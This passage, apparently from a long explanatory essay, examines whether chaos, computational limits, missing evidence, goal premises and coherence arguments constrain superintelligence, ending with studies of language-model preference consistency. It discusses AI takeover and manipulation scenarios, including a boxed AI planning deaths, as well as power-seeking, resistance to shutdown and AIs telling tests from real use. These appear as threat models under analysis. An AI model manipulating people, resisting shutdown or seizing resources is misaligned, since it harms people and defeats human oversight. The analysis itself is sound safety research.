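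*You can't predict a game of pinball*, from the same AI Impacts investigation as Heninger and Johnson's essay, describes a case where physics sets the smallest possible error. A ball bounces without friction among three round bumpers, each 2 cm in radius and 5 cm apart. Because the bumpers are curved, any error in the ball's position grows at least fivefold with each bounce. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from locating the ball more precisely than about the width of an atom, 10^−10 meters. After 12 bounces that error has grown by a factor of 5^12, to 2.4 cm, so nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next bumper or miss it. A player whose initial error was a thousand times larger could still predict about eight bounces.

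### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

A doubling time of 1.5 days is realistic. *A note on atmospheric predictability* (Bengtsson and Hodges, 2006) lists estimates that fell from about 5 days in the 1960s to 1.4 days in 2002, as weather models improved. But the formula overestimates how far ahead the weather can be predicted, because it assumes that small errors double no faster than large ones.

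Zhang, Sun and colleagues, in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, ran one of the best global weather models many times from almost identical starting conditions. Forecasts of day-to-day weather were useful for about 10 days. Cutting the differences in starting conditions to a tenth of the usual uncertainty extended this by up to 5 days, as the formula predicts. Two runs that began almost identically on December 24, 2015 still gave completely different forecasts for January 8, and only one had extreme cold over most of the United States.

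They found that an equation of this form fit the growth of the error, ε, on a scale where 1 means the forecast is no better than a random guess at the season's weather:

dε/dt = (aε + b)(1 − ε)

The term aε gives ordinary exponential growth. The constant b represents errors that spread to larger scales from small, fast processes such as thunderstorms, and it keeps the error growing even when ε is almost zero. If the equation holds, further improvements in measurement would extend forecasts by only hours or minutes. Forecasts of real weather, which seems to become unpredictable after about two weeks, would therefore not gain the 15 extra days in the worked example.

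Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains how such a limit can arise. Suppose a model forecasts well for 7 days, and each time its grid becomes twice as fine, the errors at the new smallest scale grow twice as fast. The first refinement adds 3.5 days, the next adds 1.75, and so on. Infinitely many refinements give

7 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 14 days

The limit of zero error is singular because a forecast with any error, however small, fails within a fixed time, while one with no error could last forever. Palmer wrote that nobody knew whether the equations of fluid flow strictly have this property.

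*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) challenges the two-week figure. Researchers used machine learning to adjust the starting conditions for forecasts of past weather, and the forecasts then stayed accurate for at least 33 days. However, they chose the adjustments to reduce the forecasts' error, which they could measure only because they already knew the later weather. The result shows that good enough starting conditions exist, but not that anybody could have found them in time. Weather may also be predictable for longer in an AI model than in the real atmosphere. Palmer describes an experiment in which an AI weather model failed to reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors seen in physics-based models.

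Better prediction is still valuable within the limit. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that the company's WeatherNext model can give an extra day of warning. Official hurricane track forecasts had previously gained a little less than a day of lead time per decade, according to Zhang and colleagues. In September, Lowry reported in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) that DeepMind's model had predicted storm tracks better than the US National Hurricane Center so far that year. When Hurricane Isaias formed in October, conventional models first predicted that it would head toward southeastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model correctly predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the beginning, as Meszaros reported in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026).

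These forecasts show that people had not made full use of the available observations. They don't test the two-week limit, because they cover the days before landfall.

### Predicting and manipulating a person

Heninger and Johnson's most ambitious claims are about the human brain. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) collects experiments in which neurons behave chaotically. For example, cells in the retina start to fire chaotically when a light flashes more than about 15 times per second. During an epileptic seizure, uncertainty about the brain's electrical activity doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. At half a second per doubling, measurements a million times more precise would extend a prediction by only 10 seconds.

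The evidence about ordinary thought is much weaker. Researchers disagree about whether recordings of normal brain activity show chaos or just noise, and the same neurons can behave chaotically in some conditions and regularly in others. The Max Planck Society's *Thinking too complicated?* describes a 2008 study that found that networks of neurons are, under certain conditions, more predictable than scientists had assumed. Atomic noise can make a person's decisions unpredictable only if something amplifies it at every scale from molecules to the whole brain. AI Impacts considers this likely for some parts of the brain in some circumstances, but says it is hard to show. Its article still concludes, without qualification, that nobody could completely predict or control a human brain. That may well be true, but the experiments it cites don't establish it.

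AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies this to manipulation. A superintelligence might simulate a person, test thousands of messages on the simulation, and send the one that worked best. This method fails if even an exact simulation stops matching the person within a second. The article considers it plausible, but not established, that the ceiling on persuasion is fairly low. It proposes, but does not carry out, a check of how well the most skilled human manipulators do.

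Manipulators rarely need exact predictions, though. A swindler who emails a million people needs only a few replies and doesn't have to know who will send them. In conversation, a swindler can watch how the victim reacts and change the story. The AI Impacts article accepts that statistical predictions about people may remain possible. Chaos sets no obvious limit on how much better than humans an AI could become at using such predictions.

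### Problems that take too many steps

Other questions have definite answers that no computer could reach in time. One example is who wins from a given position in chess played on larger and larger boards, with more pieces to match and no rule that cuts long games short. Computer scientists have proved that, in the worst case, any method that always answers this correctly needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the board.

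If a problem takes 2^n steps, a computer a million times faster can solve it in the same time only for n about 20 larger, so extra speed brings the same logarithmic returns as extra precision in forecasting. When n is 1,000, the problem takes about 10^301 steps. If every atom in the observable universe had performed one step in each Planck time (about 5 × 10^−44 seconds) since the Big Bang, they would have completed about 10^141 steps in total.

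For some questions, even unlimited time would not help. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

These theorems apply to methods that must handle every case, but many of the cases people care about are much easier. In 2006 researchers found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no route was shorter, although the number of possible routes has more than 380,000 digits. People can also choose problems they can solve. For example, a programmer who needs a program to stop can write one that repeats its work a fixed number of times. An approximate answer is often enough too. Stockfish beats every human at chess without having solved the game.

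People also easily mistake a slow method for a hard problem, as Kolmogorov did with multiplication. Proving that a superintelligence could not do a task requires ruling out every method, and no such proof exists for most practical tasks.

### Evidence that nobody has

Sometimes the data do not contain the answer. Suppose a spy encrypts a five-letter word by shifting each letter through the alphabet by its own random number of places. If the spy keeps the numbers secret and never reuses them, then every five-letter word could have produced the intercepted text, and each is as likely as it was before the interception. A superintelligence could still guess from other evidence, such as what spies usually write about, but it could learn nothing about the word from the intercepted letters.

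Information theory has a general version of this result. Let X be the thing an agent wants to know, D its data, and Y any conclusion it draws from D alone. If I(X; D) is the amount of information that D carries about X, then

I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; D)

Reasoning can reveal information that is hard to see in the data, but it can't add any. For example, someone who flips a fair coin 100 times to estimate its bias will typically be off by about 5 percentage points. Reducing that error to half a point takes 10,000 flips. A more intelligent observer who sees only the results, and knows nothing else about the coin, needs about as many.

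Many questions about medicine and society are like this, except that each flip may take years. Researchers who want to know whether a drug prevents dementia over ten years can look for early signs or learn from similar drugs, but if those don't answer the question, they have to wait. A commenter on the pinball article notes that people can design an mRNA vaccine in two days, then may spend a year or more testing, manufacturing and approving it. Faster thinking would do little to shorten the wait for test results.

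It is hard to say in advance how much information the existing data contain. The data behind the hurricane forecasts, for example, held more than people had found. An agent can also look for better data. Another commenter points out that a coin toss is random to a person but predictable to a robot that films the coin with a high-speed camera.

### Steering, avoiding and hedging

The main reply to these arguments is that an agent usually wants a particular result and doesn't need to predict everything that happens on the way. The pinball article argues that players cannot consistently do well if they cannot predict the ball, but it also describes how professionals succeed by catching the ball with a flipper, aiming it at a ramp that returns it to them, and staying away from the bumpers. A reviewer on LessWrong quotes the claim that the best players can keep a ball in play for days, until they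 are too tired to go on.

Where an agent can't avoid chaos, it may be able to correct errors before they grow. Suppose a device measures the pinball's path after each bounce and nudges the ball back to within 0.1 mm of where it should be. Errors grow about fivefold per bounce, so the ball is never much more than 0.5 mm off, even after 10,000 bounces. Without the nudges, a 0.1 mm error would grow to more than 6 cm after four bounces. One commenter gives the example of fusion reactors, whose hot gas is extremely chaotic but stays in place because fast control systems keep adjusting the magnetic fields. These systems are not very intelligent. According to the commenter, fast reactions, good predictions and strong interventions can partly replace one another.

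*Chaos in Humans* explains that this kind of control requires the agent to influence whatever the chaos amplifies before the errors become too large. Designers can arrange this for a fusion reactor, but it is much harder for a hurricane. ThatsMaths' *Can We Control the Weather?* (2022) reports that two Japanese scientists made tiny changes to a very simple model of the weather to keep it in one of its two patterns. *Targeted adaptive chaos control of regimes and eddy strength* (Liu, Huang and Lall, 2026) studies control in two simple models of the same family. In the real atmosphere, a small push in the right place might redirect a storm, but finding that place would take a more precise forecast than chaos allows, so the agent would have to push much harder or keep adjusting.

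An agent can also prepare for several outcomes without knowing which will happen. Weather services typically run about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting conditions, and Palmer describes relief agencies that send supplies before a disaster if enough of the forecasts predict one. If sending supplies early costs $1 million and prevents $10 million of harm when a storm hits, an agency should send them whenever the chance of a storm is above 10 percent.

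*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that if chaos made planning impossible, it would make human planning impossible too. People manage because much of the world is regular, and nobody has shown that people have already found all the regularities worth finding. Heninger and Johnson concede much of this. AI Impacts says that engineers can sometimes remove or control chaos in a system, and that truly unpredictable systems are rarer than chaotic ones. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that people assisted by narrower AI systems could compete with a superintelligence, because long-term success depends less on detailed prediction. AI Impacts thinks this is probably wrong, since people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable.

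### Which arguments lose a premise

The clearest example of a plan that chaos makes unworkable comes from a story that AI Impacts says it has heard but never seen in writing. An AI locked in a box says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice, and this sets off a chain of events that ends, as the AI planned, in factories that kill everyone. Such a chain would almost certainly include a chaotic process, which the AI could neither see nor correct for, however intelligent it was.

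It is doubtful that a superintelligence could find the exact words to make any given person do anything, but arguments from chaos have not refuted this claim. An AI could cure aging by thinking about the existing literature only if the literature contains enough evidence. Similarly, an AI could recognize every test only if every test differed detectably from real use, and some tests might not.

Limits on prediction only slightly weaken arguments that require an AI to be more capable than people, not all-knowing. An AI can design better computers than people do, or outmaneuver them in a conflict, without forecasting next month's weather, which its opponents can't forecast either. But if it has to steer events because it can't predict them, it must keep observing and intervening. That requires continued access to the world and gives people more opportunities to notice what it is doing and cut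 it off.

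## Hidden premises about goals and costs

An agent has to keep working to steer a world it cannot predict, but an intelligent agent will not necessarily do so. Stockfish plays chess far better than any human, and it stops when the game ends. Yet in many limit arguments, an agent given an ordinary task, such as making paperclips, never stops and ends up using everything within reach. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that saying an agent will pursue its goal is a much weaker claim than saying it will do so to a catastrophic degree. The stronger claim needs premises about what the agent values and what it loses by acting, and writers often rely on these without stating them.

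### Six premises

Suppose an AI runs a paperclip factory. The usual reasoning that it would turn the whole planet into paperclips relies on something like all six of these premises:

| Premise | If the premise is false, the AI might |
|---|---|
| The goal is about the state of the world | write a good production schedule and have no stake in whether anyone follows it |
| More is always better, or the AI can never be sure it has enough | fill an order for a million paperclips and stop |
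| The goal extends far into the future | ignore any investment that pays off after Friday, because only this week's paperclips count |
| Thinking and acting cost the AI nothing | stop when another paperclip is worth less than the effort of making it |
| No rule or other value limits the means | buy steel but refuse to steal it |
| The goal stays fixed | switch to staples when its owner changes the order |

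An AI could be highly intelligent whether or not these premises hold. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gives the example of Google's translation system, which has no goal beyond translating a given sentence. A superintelligent translator could have the same goal. It would need to know a great deal about chemistry, sports and human motives to translate well, but it would use that knowledge only to translate.

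Bostrom states the premise about the future in his argument for self-preservation, which begins with an agent whose final goal "extends some way into the future." Grace describes the opposite case, a chess player who mainly wants to win the current game, with the clock running, and so shouldn't spend the game raising money to get better at chess. However, a short horizon doesn't make an agent safe, because an AI that cares only about paperclips made by Friday has no reason to avoid damage that appears on Saturday.

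In *Superintelligence 12*, part of a 2014 online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant suggested restricting the means by telling an AI to make ten paperclips "without killing people or otherwise disturbing or destroying the world." The participant argued that if an AI couldn't understand this restriction, we would have no reason to think it could understand "make ten paperclips" either. That is a fair point about understanding, but developers would also have to make the AI care about the restriction. "Disturbing the world" is also harder to define than "paperclip", since every action disturbs something.

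Bostrom argues that agents generally have a reason to keep their final goals fixed, because an agent whose goals changed would stop working toward its present ones. But he lists several exceptions. An agent might make keeping its promises a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they will make deals with it. It might also delete part of its goals if that part is likely to be worth less than the resources needed to store it.

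### When to stop checking

The premises about certainty and cost work together, as a small calculation shows. Suppose an agent has finished a task but thinks there is a 1 percent chance that it failed. Each time it checks its work and fixes what it finds, it halves that chance. Success is worth 1, failure is worth 0, and each check costs 0.0005. After n checks, its expected utility is

EU(n) = 1 − 0.01/2ⁿ − 0.0005n

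| Check | Chance of failure afterward | Gain from this check | Cost of this check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.0025 | 0.0005 |
| 3 | 0.125% | 0.00125 | 0.0005 |
| 4 | 0.0625% | 0.000625 | 0.0005 |
| 5 | 0.03125% | 0.0003125 | 0.0005 |

The fifth check would cost more than it gains, so the agent stops after four checks and accepts a 1 in 1,600 chance of failure. If checks were free, each further check would still gain a little, so the agent would never stop checking.

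This is a singular limit, because the agent eventually stops checking at any cost above zero but never stops at zero cost. If each check costs a thousandth as much, the agent stops after 14 checks, and if each costs a millionth as much, it stops after 24.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that even a finite goal can lead to unlimited effort when further effort sacrifices nothing the agent values. Suppose an AI's only goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. After it has made and counted them, its senses or memory might still be wrong, and a careful reasoner never puts the chance of this at exactly zero. Counting again, or building a bigger computer to look for obscure ways it might have failed, always raises its expected utility slightly. If extra paperclips do no harm, it can keep making those too. A summary from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies quotes Bostrom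 as saying the AI would do this to reduce a "perhaps astronomically small" probability of having fallen short.

The argument works if the AI values nothing except having a million paperclips. Time, electricity and other people's property don't matter to such an AI, so it has a reason to stop checking only if checking endangers the paperclips. Suppose each check carries a 1 in 10,000 chance that people will retaliate by destroying the paperclips. The AI in the calculation would then stop after six checks. But an AI powerful enough to prevent retaliation wouldn't have this reason to stop.

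*A Little Puzzle about Termination* discusses a machine that is supposed to make 32 paperclips and then halt. People have suggested several ways to make such a machine stop. One commenter proposed giving it the goal of making 32 paperclips and halting as quickly as possible. Because this goal penalizes delay, the machine would check its work only until halting was worth more to it than further certainty.

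Another suggestion is to count the task as done once the AI is 95 percent sure of success. According to IEET, Bostrom replies that the AI might not reach 95 percent in a way that people would find sensible. This shows that a threshold doesn't guarantee restraint, which is a weaker claim than his original one that the AI would go to extremes. With the threshold, more effort no longer always makes the AI do better by its own standards. It has no reason to prefer a planet-sized computer to a simple count, so it could do either.

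A deadline removes an AI's reason to keep working after it passes. If the AI has to make the paperclips by noon, nothing it does after noon can turn a failure into a success, but it still has every reason to be thorough before then.

### The critics' case

Grace thinks the case for AI risk may use "goal-directed" in more than one sense. The reasons to expect goal-directed AI, such as its usefulness to businesses, may support expecting only mildly goal-directed systems, while the reasons to fear it apply to a utility maximizer, which takes every worthwhile opportunity to advance its goal. Grace calls systems that push toward a goal without being utility maximizers "pseudo-agents". In her view, every real agent, including every human, is a pseudo-agent, because exact maximization takes too much computation.

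Pseudo-agents vary widely. Grace imagines a series of thermostats that starts with an ordinary one, then one that also controls the windows. A much later system in the series buys research and builds a mining empire to keep your room at 68 degrees. She also imagines a robot that tidies a house by following a huge number of rules, such as "if body is in hallway, move North". It reliably tidies the house, but it never looks for new ways to do so and has no tendency to become more like a maximizer.

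This robot would be lost in an unfamiliar house, so it is a poor model for an AI that does original research. Grace's better example is an AI that tries to make Walmart profitable. It plans strategy and forecasts business conditions, but it doesn't invent nanotechnology to manipulate everyone's brain, because its designers gave it a different pattern of behavior. Whether a system this capable would keep to that pattern depends partly on whether agents tend to make their preferences more consistent.

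Grace also argues that if maximizers cause disasters whenever their goals are slightly wrong, customers have a reason to avoid them. Employers often prefer workers who predictably follow rules to workers who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. She expects the market to settle on a moderate degree of goal-directedness, though probably more than is good for society, since some of the harm would fall on people other than the buyer. A participant in *Superintelligence 12* said that no one would "pay the electricity bill for such an indecisive maximizer."

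Drexler starts from Bostrom's own orthogonality thesis. If almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, then a superintelligence can have the goal of completing one limited task. Self-preservation and acquiring resources help with a wide range of goals, but Drexler argues that all of those goals are indefinite in scope and duration. Long-term schemes waste resources when a task has a budget and an end date, so training a system harder on such a task can make it less likely to pursue them. He thinks that essentially all practical work, including developing new AI systems, divides naturally into tasks like this, and that separate systems can do them.

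Drexler acknowledges that a narrow subject isn't enough to limit a task. He recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking around 1990 that turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery would serve the goal of playing the best possible game of chess. Drexler also warns that an AI with internet access, told to maximize the money flowing into an account, could bet on a stock price falling and then crash a power grid. His argument therefore shows that developers could build superintelligent systems that have no use for unlimited resources, but not that they will. Six years later, in a newsletter piece titled *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) traced our intuitions about intelligence to the fact that every intelligence we have known evolved.

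Other critics doubt that an AI would have a single overriding goal. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) notes that AI systems learn from texts that express many, often inconsistent, goals and values, and argues that obsession with one goal would make an AI useful only in a very small niche. *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* responds to Yudkowsky's example of developers trying to get an AI to copy a strawberry down to the cellular level without destroying the world. The essay argues that nobody could raise a human to value only copying strawberries, and that training an AI to do so would also be hard, because models learn behavior roughly in proportion to the available examples and there are almost none of strawberry copying. It also argues that an AI that could do the task would have many other values.

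### Replies about intelligence and preferences

Some defenders state their premises openly. *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* builds on a paper that identifies six assumptions that together imply a sufficiently advanced agent planning over the long term in an unknown environment would kill everyone. The essay then estimates how likely the assumptions are to hold. In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) reply that existing work already answers Grace's objections or that slight changes to the argument remove them. Such a change can rescue the argument only if it supplies the missing premises.

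On the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that having many goals makes an AI harder, rather than easier, to satisfy (*Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*). People want only so much oxygen, but many would go on improving the world for as long as it was easy, so someone with both desires is never fully satisfied. An AI likewise stays unsatisfied if it has even one goal that it can never fully achieve, be certain it has achieved, or stop defending. The more complicated its goals, the more likely it is to have one like that. Even an AI that only wanted a particular car to be red could spend energy checking its color and building defenses so that nobody ever painted it blue.

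This reply doesn't depend on how intelligent the AI is. It drops the premise that the AI has a single goal but still assumes that the unsatisfied desire outweighs the drawbacks of acting on it and the AI's other values. Many people always want more money but would never rob a bank. The red car example also assumes a long time horizon, because an AI that has to make the car red by noon has no reason to guard it afterward. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a superintelligence would give up little by leaving humans alone, but they say it would still need a reason to do so. Whether it has one depends on its other values.

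Greater intelligence affects how much effort an agent needs more directly than it affects the agent's goals. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a smarter agent with more resources gets more done with the same effort. They sometimes ask people who deny having vast ambitions whether they would consider wiping out malaria if a friendly genie made it easy. Similarly, an AI that now leaves the world alone because changing it takes too much work might start changing it once that becomes easy.

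How much this matters depends on whether the value of further effort levels off. In the checking example, a millionfold drop in the effort per check raised the number of checks only from 4 to 24. But suppose an agent values every extra paperclip at 1, however many it has. If it must give up something it values at 2 to make each one, it makes none. If it gives up only 0.5, it makes as many as it can. In both examples, only losses to the agent count. Destroying a town to make room for a factory might be terrible for people while the agent loses almost nothing.

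Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that a satisficer, an agent that accepts any option that is good enough, would stay lazy. In *Can we just make it lazy?*, they argue that a smart enough satisficer might find it just as easy to build a harder-working mind and give it the job. It also wouldn't mind making itself less lazy if that took little effort. This is partly an argument about intelligence, because only a capable agent could build such a mind. But as with the 95 percent threshold, the argument shows only that the agent might build one. A satisficer with a rule against building other agents would choose something else.

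### Forecasts about developers and competition

The claim that companies won't build lazy AI is a forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares think competition rules it out, because customers want their requests met and companies want to make money. They cite OpenAI's o1 as a profitable, tenacious agent. They add that training an AI to be lazy would produce only a superficial fix. In their view, "push on reality in the following direction" is a simpler and more stable structure for planning than pushing a little but not too hard. They present this claim about what training produces as a recurring lesson from research on the problem, without a proof.

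Developers may also want agents that plan far ahead. Grace replies that people often have goals that are years away, but rarely a hundred years away, so demand for AI with very long-term goals might be limited. She allows that such goals might arise in training without anyone intending them. A customer who wants an AI to work on a project for six months wants a persistent agent, but the project can still have a budget and a delivery date. So evidence that companies are building more persistent agents supports part of the defenders' forecast, but doesn't show that those agents have goals with no end point.

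Some AI preferences might take few resources to satisfy. In *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, the AI safety organization Redwood Research suggests that satisfying them could help while an AI largely wants to cooperate. It warns that the AI might then try less hard, which would put off customers, although a small amount of training might fix that. It also thinks the method would no longer be enough once such AIs were vastly more powerful than humanity.

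Defenders can grant that most AI systems will have limits and still argue that one unrestrained agent is enough. This argument assumes that someone will build one, by accident or on purpose, and that it could overcome everybody else, including people with other AI systems. Drexler accepts that advanced AI services could make dangerous agents easier to build, but he expects such agents to emerge in a world that already has superintelligent-level services, some of which could help contain them. In terms of the formula c/(c + m), where c is an agent's capability and m is the strength of whatever opposes it, he expects m to be large by the time anyone builds an agent with a large c.

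## Whether capable agents come to maximize a single goal

Most real agents pursue their goals without exactly maximizing anything. According to one influential argument, capable agents will come to maximize expected utility, because inconsistent preferences make them lose things they want. If the argument works, we can predict that a superintelligence will do this even if we don't know how it was built.

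### Three taxi rides

Suppose you would rather be in San Francisco than Berkeley, in San Jose than San Francisco, and in Berkeley than San Jose, and you will pay $50 for a taxi to a city you like better. If you start in Berkeley, you take three rides, spend $150 and end up back in Berkeley, ready to go around again. As long as you also want money, you would have done better to stay where you were. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* gives this example, which Yudkowsky adapts from Omohundro.

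A theorem by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern connects consistency with expected utility. It says that an agent's preferences among gambles fit some utility function, whose expected value the agent always prefers to be higher, if they meet four conditions:

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or considers them exactly equal.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The taxi rider breaks this rule.
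- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: an agent that prefers A to B also prefers a 10 percent chance of A to a 10 percent chance of B, if the same thing happens the rest of the time.

People often break the last rule. Most would take a certain $1 million over a 90 percent chance of $5 million, but would take a 9 percent chance of $5 million over a 10 percent chance of $1 million. If $0 has a utility of 0, the first choice requires

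U($1 million) > 0.9 × U($5 million)

and the second requires the opposite, as you can see by dividing both of its probabilities by 0.1.

Arbital shows how someone with these preferences could waste money. A switch is set to a 10 percent chance of $1 million, and you pay a cent to move it to a 9 percent chance of $5 million. Two ten-sided dice decide the result, and you win nothing unless the first one shows a 9. It does, so you now have a choice between a certain $1 million and a 90 percent chance of $5 million, and you pay another cent to move the switch back to the certain $1 million.

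An agent can meet all four conditions without being single-minded. Someone who cares about family, music and money, and trades them off at consistent rates, also maximizes expected utility. The theorem gives an agent a single scale of value, but that scale can cover any number of things. To conclude that the agent would be a paperclip maximizer, we would still need the premises about unlimited goals and free effort.

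### What Yudkowsky claims

Yudkowsky doesn't expect capable agents to be perfectly coherent, because no bounded agent could do all the necessary calculation. For example, an agent might think a theorem is probably false, and then be asked how likely it is that the theorem and a certain lemma are both true. The agent now sees how the lemma would prove the theorem, so it gives a higher probability than it gave the theorem alone. These answers are inconsistent, because two statements can't be more likely to both be true than one of them is to be true.

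He claims that optimization removes the losses people could foresee. An agent may notice that it keeps paying for taxis and change its habits, or its programmers may notice, or training may reward versions of the agent that waste less. If humans can easily predict a particular wasteful mistake, the agent or its developers can predict it too. We should therefore not expect to be able to name an inconsistency in advance, and in that sense the agent will appear coherent to us. This argument applies the idea of efficiency to the agent's preferences and beliefs.

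Yudkowsky lists several ways this could fail:

- An inconsistency might do the agent no harm, so that fixing it is not worth even a little computing power.
- The process that makes an agent intelligent might overlook some type of inconsistency. The agent would also have to tolerate it, or it would fix the problem itself.
- Developers might get a powerful agent by running fixed algorithms on enormous computers, and then prevent it from modifying itself or building other agents.
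- There might be something better than probability theory and expected utility that nobody has discovered.
- Some of the many possible designs for a mind probably escape the argument for reasons nobody has thought of.

He concludes that a plan for building safe AI should not depend on the AI becoming coherent. He thus treats coherence as a default expectation, which is much weaker than the claim that mathematics forces every intelligent agent to maximize expected utility.

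### Can any behavior be incoherent?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects that any behavior can count as coherent. For example, a robot that only twitches on the floor perfectly maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to the exact history in which it makes those twitches and 0 to every other history. We can define such a function for any agent, so we learn nothing about what an agent will do from knowing that it is coherent.

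One reply is to restrict what counts as an outcome. Nobody designing or training an AI would care about the exact pattern of its twitches, so we could treat all such patterns as the same outcome. Then no utility function would favor one pattern over another. Shah agrees that nobody would build an AI with such strange preferences, but he points out that this is a fact about the people who build AI and does not follow from the theorem.

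Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, argues that nobody has defined coherence in a way that applies to real behavior. The von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions apply to an agent's hypothetical choices among known gambles at one moment, whereas the taxi rider makes a series of actual choices over time. The trip was a waste if the rider cares only about where they are and how much money they have, but not if they enjoy riding in circles. We could rule out preferences about whole histories, but many reasonable goals are of this kind. For instance, an author might want at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years, and no snapshot of the world could show whether she had succeeded.

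Ngo adds that an agent never faces the same choice twice. The rider who returns to Berkeley, for example, is older and remembers the trip. We normally ignore such differences, but the theorem doesn't specify which ones to ignore.

Shah and Ngo are right about the theorem. We can call the taxi rides a waste only if we assume something about what the rider wants. In practice, we often know enough to make that assumption. If a company's purchasing software sells the same steel back and forth at a loss, its owners won't doubt that the trades are a waste. But then the prediction that somebody will fix the software relies on what we know about companies.

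### Must an inconsistent agent lose?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes a different step, the common claim that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and others like it prove an agent must maximize expected utility or suffer avoidable losses. He points out that the theorems establish only which preferences a utility function can represent, and that the claim about losses needs a separate argument.

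He thinks that argument fails for completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between a job as a musician and a job as a lawyer, even when one of them pays $1,000 more. It might swap the musician's job for the lawyer's, then swap back to the musician's job at $1,000 less pay, losing $1,000 for nothing. It can avoid this by never choosing something worse than an option it has already turned down. It then refuses the second swap, and it still has no preference between the two careers.

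A defender can reply that this rule makes the agent act more and more as if its preferences were complete, since each option it turns down restricts its later choices. How far this goes depends on which choices the agent faces. The dispute matters for safety because Thornley has proposed training AI systems to have no preference between being shut down earlier and later, so that they have no reason to resist shutdown.

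Adam Bales, also a philosopher, examines the argument that advanced AI will avoid exploitation and so must act as if it maximizes expected utility. He concludes that the argument fails, but thinks the failure is informative about how to model advanced AI. An agent can avoid exploitation without acting as if it maximizes expected utility. If it refused every trade, it would never pay for a pointless taxi ride, whatever its preferences. It would also miss every good trade, so a capable agent probably wouldn't adopt this policy, but that again depends on what the agent wants.

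### A pressure of unknown strength

Grace accepts Shah's objection but thinks there is still a pressure toward coherence, which she describes in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021). This pressure changes an agent only if the agent can detect the inconsistency and alter its own preferences, and if the likely losses are large enough to be worth the trouble. The agent must also regard them as losses. The taxi rider could instead reason that each ride was worth $50, so spending $150 on all three was good.

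Grace also argues that agents that become more coherent will usually become more goal-directed. A creature might be indifferent about trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one. If it becomes consistent, it will probably settle on a rate of about twelve. It could also become consistent by ceasing to care about balls and wanting only to ride a dolphin, but there is no reason to expect that. With a fixed rate it wastes less, so it gets more of what it already wanted. Similarly, a company that changes its strategy with every new chief executive makes less progress than one that sticks to a plan.

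This seems right, and it answers Shah's example of the twitching robot, since an AI that starts out caring about money or test scores is unlikely to change itself into something that only twitches. But Grace says the pressure may be so weak that it often doesn't matter, and no theorem establishes how strong it is.

In *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, the blogger DragonGod doubts that intelligence leads to a single fixed utility function. Humans and other animals have values that influence them only in some situations, and DragonGod asks why they aren't more coherent if intelligence tends to produce coherence. One commenter replies that agents will fix the conflicts they notice but won't turn themselves into maximizers, because that would go against their current values. Another replies that agents with changeable values could still build a maximizer, whether or not it was wise.

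### Are larger language models more consistent?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether the preferences of 23 language models were coherent. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred, with the options in both orders, and counted cycles like the taxi rider's. A model that chose at random would produce cycles in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced them in less than 1 percent.

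They also gave each outcome a utility score, with some random variation, and found that these scores predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average of its possible results. The researchers then tested whether the scores predicted answers to open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest score just over 60 percent of the time.

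Those answers were mostly about imaginary situations. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, instead made 20 models do the tasks they chose. When the models chose which of two questions to answer, more capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. Excluding six models that strongly favored whichever option was in a certain position weakened the correlation slightly, to −0.60. When the models chose between work tasks from different industries, the correlation without such models was only −0.25, which could easily be chance.

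Results from other tests are more mixed. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models' choices among investment portfolios were between 95.7 and 100 percent transitive. But their choices violated another common assumption, that adding a third option shouldn't change how someone chooses between the first two.

Mazeika and colleagues treat the remaining inconsistencies as random variation around one ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this assumption on seven models. If a model has one ranking plus ordinary noise, and it picks A over B 70 percent of the time and B over C 80 percent of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80 percent of the time. The models broke this rule too often for noise to explain. In one set of moral dilemmas, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice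 a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete.

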